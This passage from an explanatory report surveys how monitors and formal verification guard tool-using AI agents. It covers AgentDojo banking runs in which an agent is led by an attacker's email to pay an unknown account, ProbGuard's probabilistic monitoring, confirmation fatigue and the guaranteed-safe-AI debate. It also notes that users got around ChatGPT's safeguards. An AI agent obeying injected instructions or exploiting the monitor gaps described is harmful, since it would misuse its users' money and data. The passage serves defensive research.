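Much of this is due to how the recordings were made. An AgentDojo user writes only one message, at the start, so no run can contain an approval of something the agent proposed. The rule "a transfer needs an earlier approval" therefore treats every transfer as suspicious. In recordings from τ-bench, where customers take about seven turns on average, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. The 29.3% is therefore a poor estimate of what a deployed monitor would do, but it shows how a sensible rule fails when the record lacks the facts the rule depends on.

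More specific rules were better at separating harmless runs from attacks. For example, in two banking runs the agent may make the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One run pays a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while the other pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule that flags only transfers to unknown recipients would flag just the second run. Compared with the general rule on money, this rule flagged 6 rather than 11 of the 25 harmless banking runs, but it detected 70.0% rather than 79.2% of successful attacks. The list of known recipients has to come from the bank's own records, because an attacker can write text that imitates them. The rule also still flags payments to new suppliers.

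### Predicting trouble from past runs

All of these rules give a yes or no. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later. They record runs of the agent and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. From the recordings they estimate the probability of moving from state *s* to state *t*:

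*P*(*s* → *t*) = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of recorded steps from *s* to *t*, *N* the number of all recorded steps from *s*, and *k* the number of states that could follow *s*. The added 1 keeps a possible step from getting probability zero merely because it never occurred in the recordings. The result is a *Markov chain*, a state machine with probabilities on its steps.

Suppose a robot must not stay away too long while the stove is on, and the estimates are:

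| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stove on, robot in the kitchen | Stove off | 0.8 |
| Stove on, robot in the kitchen | Stove on, robot away | 0.2 |
| Stove on, robot away | Stove on, robot in the kitchen | 0.7 |
| Stove on, robot away | Away too long | 0.3 |

Let *x* be the probability of staying safe when the robot starts in the kitchen and *y* the probability when it starts elsewhere. Then *x* = 0.8 + 0.2*y* and *y* = 0.7*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.93 and *y* ≈ 0.65. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen, while one with a threshold of 0.95 intervenes as soon as the stove is on.

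The results depended mostly on the choice of threshold. A household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.60%, but completed tasks fell to 10.42%. When the monitor sent the agent a warning instead of stopping it, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks. In a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms on safe drives and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning before a violation. At 0.5 the false alarm rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%.

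Given enough recordings, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Depending on the scenario, this takes 185 to 1,016 recordings for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. Wang and Wei used 30 per scenario, which they acknowledge is too few for the guarantee, so their experiments show that the monitor can be useful but do not guarantee its accuracy.

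The guarantee also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen equally often to answer the phone and to carry groceries, and comes back in time after 90% of the calls and 50% of the grocery trips. The states don't record why it left, so the chain contains the average, 70%, and the monitor calculates a 65% chance of staying safe. The true figure is about 84% for a phone call and 47% for groceries. More recordings would only make the 65% more precise. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

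A learned chain also describes only the agent whose behavior was recorded. If the company switches to another language model, the probabilities may no longer apply, whereas a specification that leaves the model's choices open stays valid. Probabilities therefore work better as an early warning alongside fixed guards than as a replacement for them.

### Asking a person and checking assumptions

Human confirmation can cover cases that no formula can decide, but people have limited patience. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It flags about 10 harmful calls and 100 harmless ones, so about one in eleven flagged calls is harmful. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* warns that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit.

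The paper suggests asking the user to confirm only ambiguous or high-stakes actions and handling the rest automatically. The calendar harness would block private details from going into emails, require a notice to every participant after a change, and allow the first such notice without asking. It would ask the user only whether to include something private. The researchers modelled this in Alloy. The checker quickly found a leak in the model without the policies, but found none within its bounds once they were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the policies.

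The harness can also test whether the specification still fits the shop. If customers start giving orders away in a shop whose specification has no action for that, the database will show a change that the specification cannot explain:

```
when the harness reads the record:
    if no sequence of permitted steps leads from the previous record to this one:
        pause every call that changes data, and alert an engineer
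```

This is trace validation during the run. It makes silent errors visible, but it covers only the variables that the harness reads, and it reacts only after the first unexplained change has happened. Pausing must also be safe. A refund agent can wait until Monday, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil needs a safer response than stopping.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Narrow tools and sandboxes keep the agent's surroundings simple. A more ambitious proposal is to describe those surroundings well enough to prove something about them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that formal verification needs formal descriptions of a system, its environment and the property to be verified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme on similar components. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs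 affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

Their main argument is that testing cannot rule out failures nobody has found. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. No model predicts people well, so they propose treating people as specifiers treat language models, by allowing a whole set of behaviors and proving that the property holds for every one.

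Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that every proof about the physical world is a proof about a rough approximation of it. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

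Detailed models of living things are also far out of reach. Dickson writes that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The data needed to start a whole-body simulation would also be missing. A Google project's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

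The disagreement is partly about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson mostly attacks the promise of a zero failure rate, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of failure. They answer the objection about complexity by including uncertainty in the model. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proof about *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the labels. This reply is sound, but with an error of 1% per step, a proof about 100 steps is only guaranteed to hold with a probability of about 37%.

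They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This argument seems weaker, because an agent can succeed by observing what happens and correcting its course, without a model that would support a proof. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

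One reader objected that Dickson had argued against a stronger claim than the one being made. A DNA synthesizer needs only a list of sequences to provably refuse to make certain pathogens, and it doesn't have to simulate bodies. The objection is fair, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Steve Omohundro, whose work with Max Tegmark Dickson had criticized, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems for which a proof is possible. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behavior, such as never driving two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter said nobody could even write down the requirement that the program's normal requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Omohundro then described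 the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

Omohundro also predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Dickson expected AI to help little with formal models until it was too late. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries show that Omohundro was right about software. But those proofs assume a model of the processor and the operating system, so they don't show whether anyone can model a kitchen or a human body.

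*SENTINEL* (2025) tests household agents in two simulators. It checks whether the language model interprets a safety rule correctly, whether its plan obeys the rule, and whether the resulting movements do. It combines several simulated runs into a tree and checks them all against a detailed physical version of the rule. This can reveal unsafe behavior that checking the plan alone would miss, but it doesn't cover cases where a real object, such as a pan, behaves differently from the simulated one.

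*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggested a more modest goal for systems whose designers only partly know the environment, that of verifying that the system acts correctly given what it knows. Most guards for tool-using agents do this. An engineer can prove that the refund agent never refunds an order whose record already shows a refund, but the record may be wrong, so the shop still has to check its records against the bank's.
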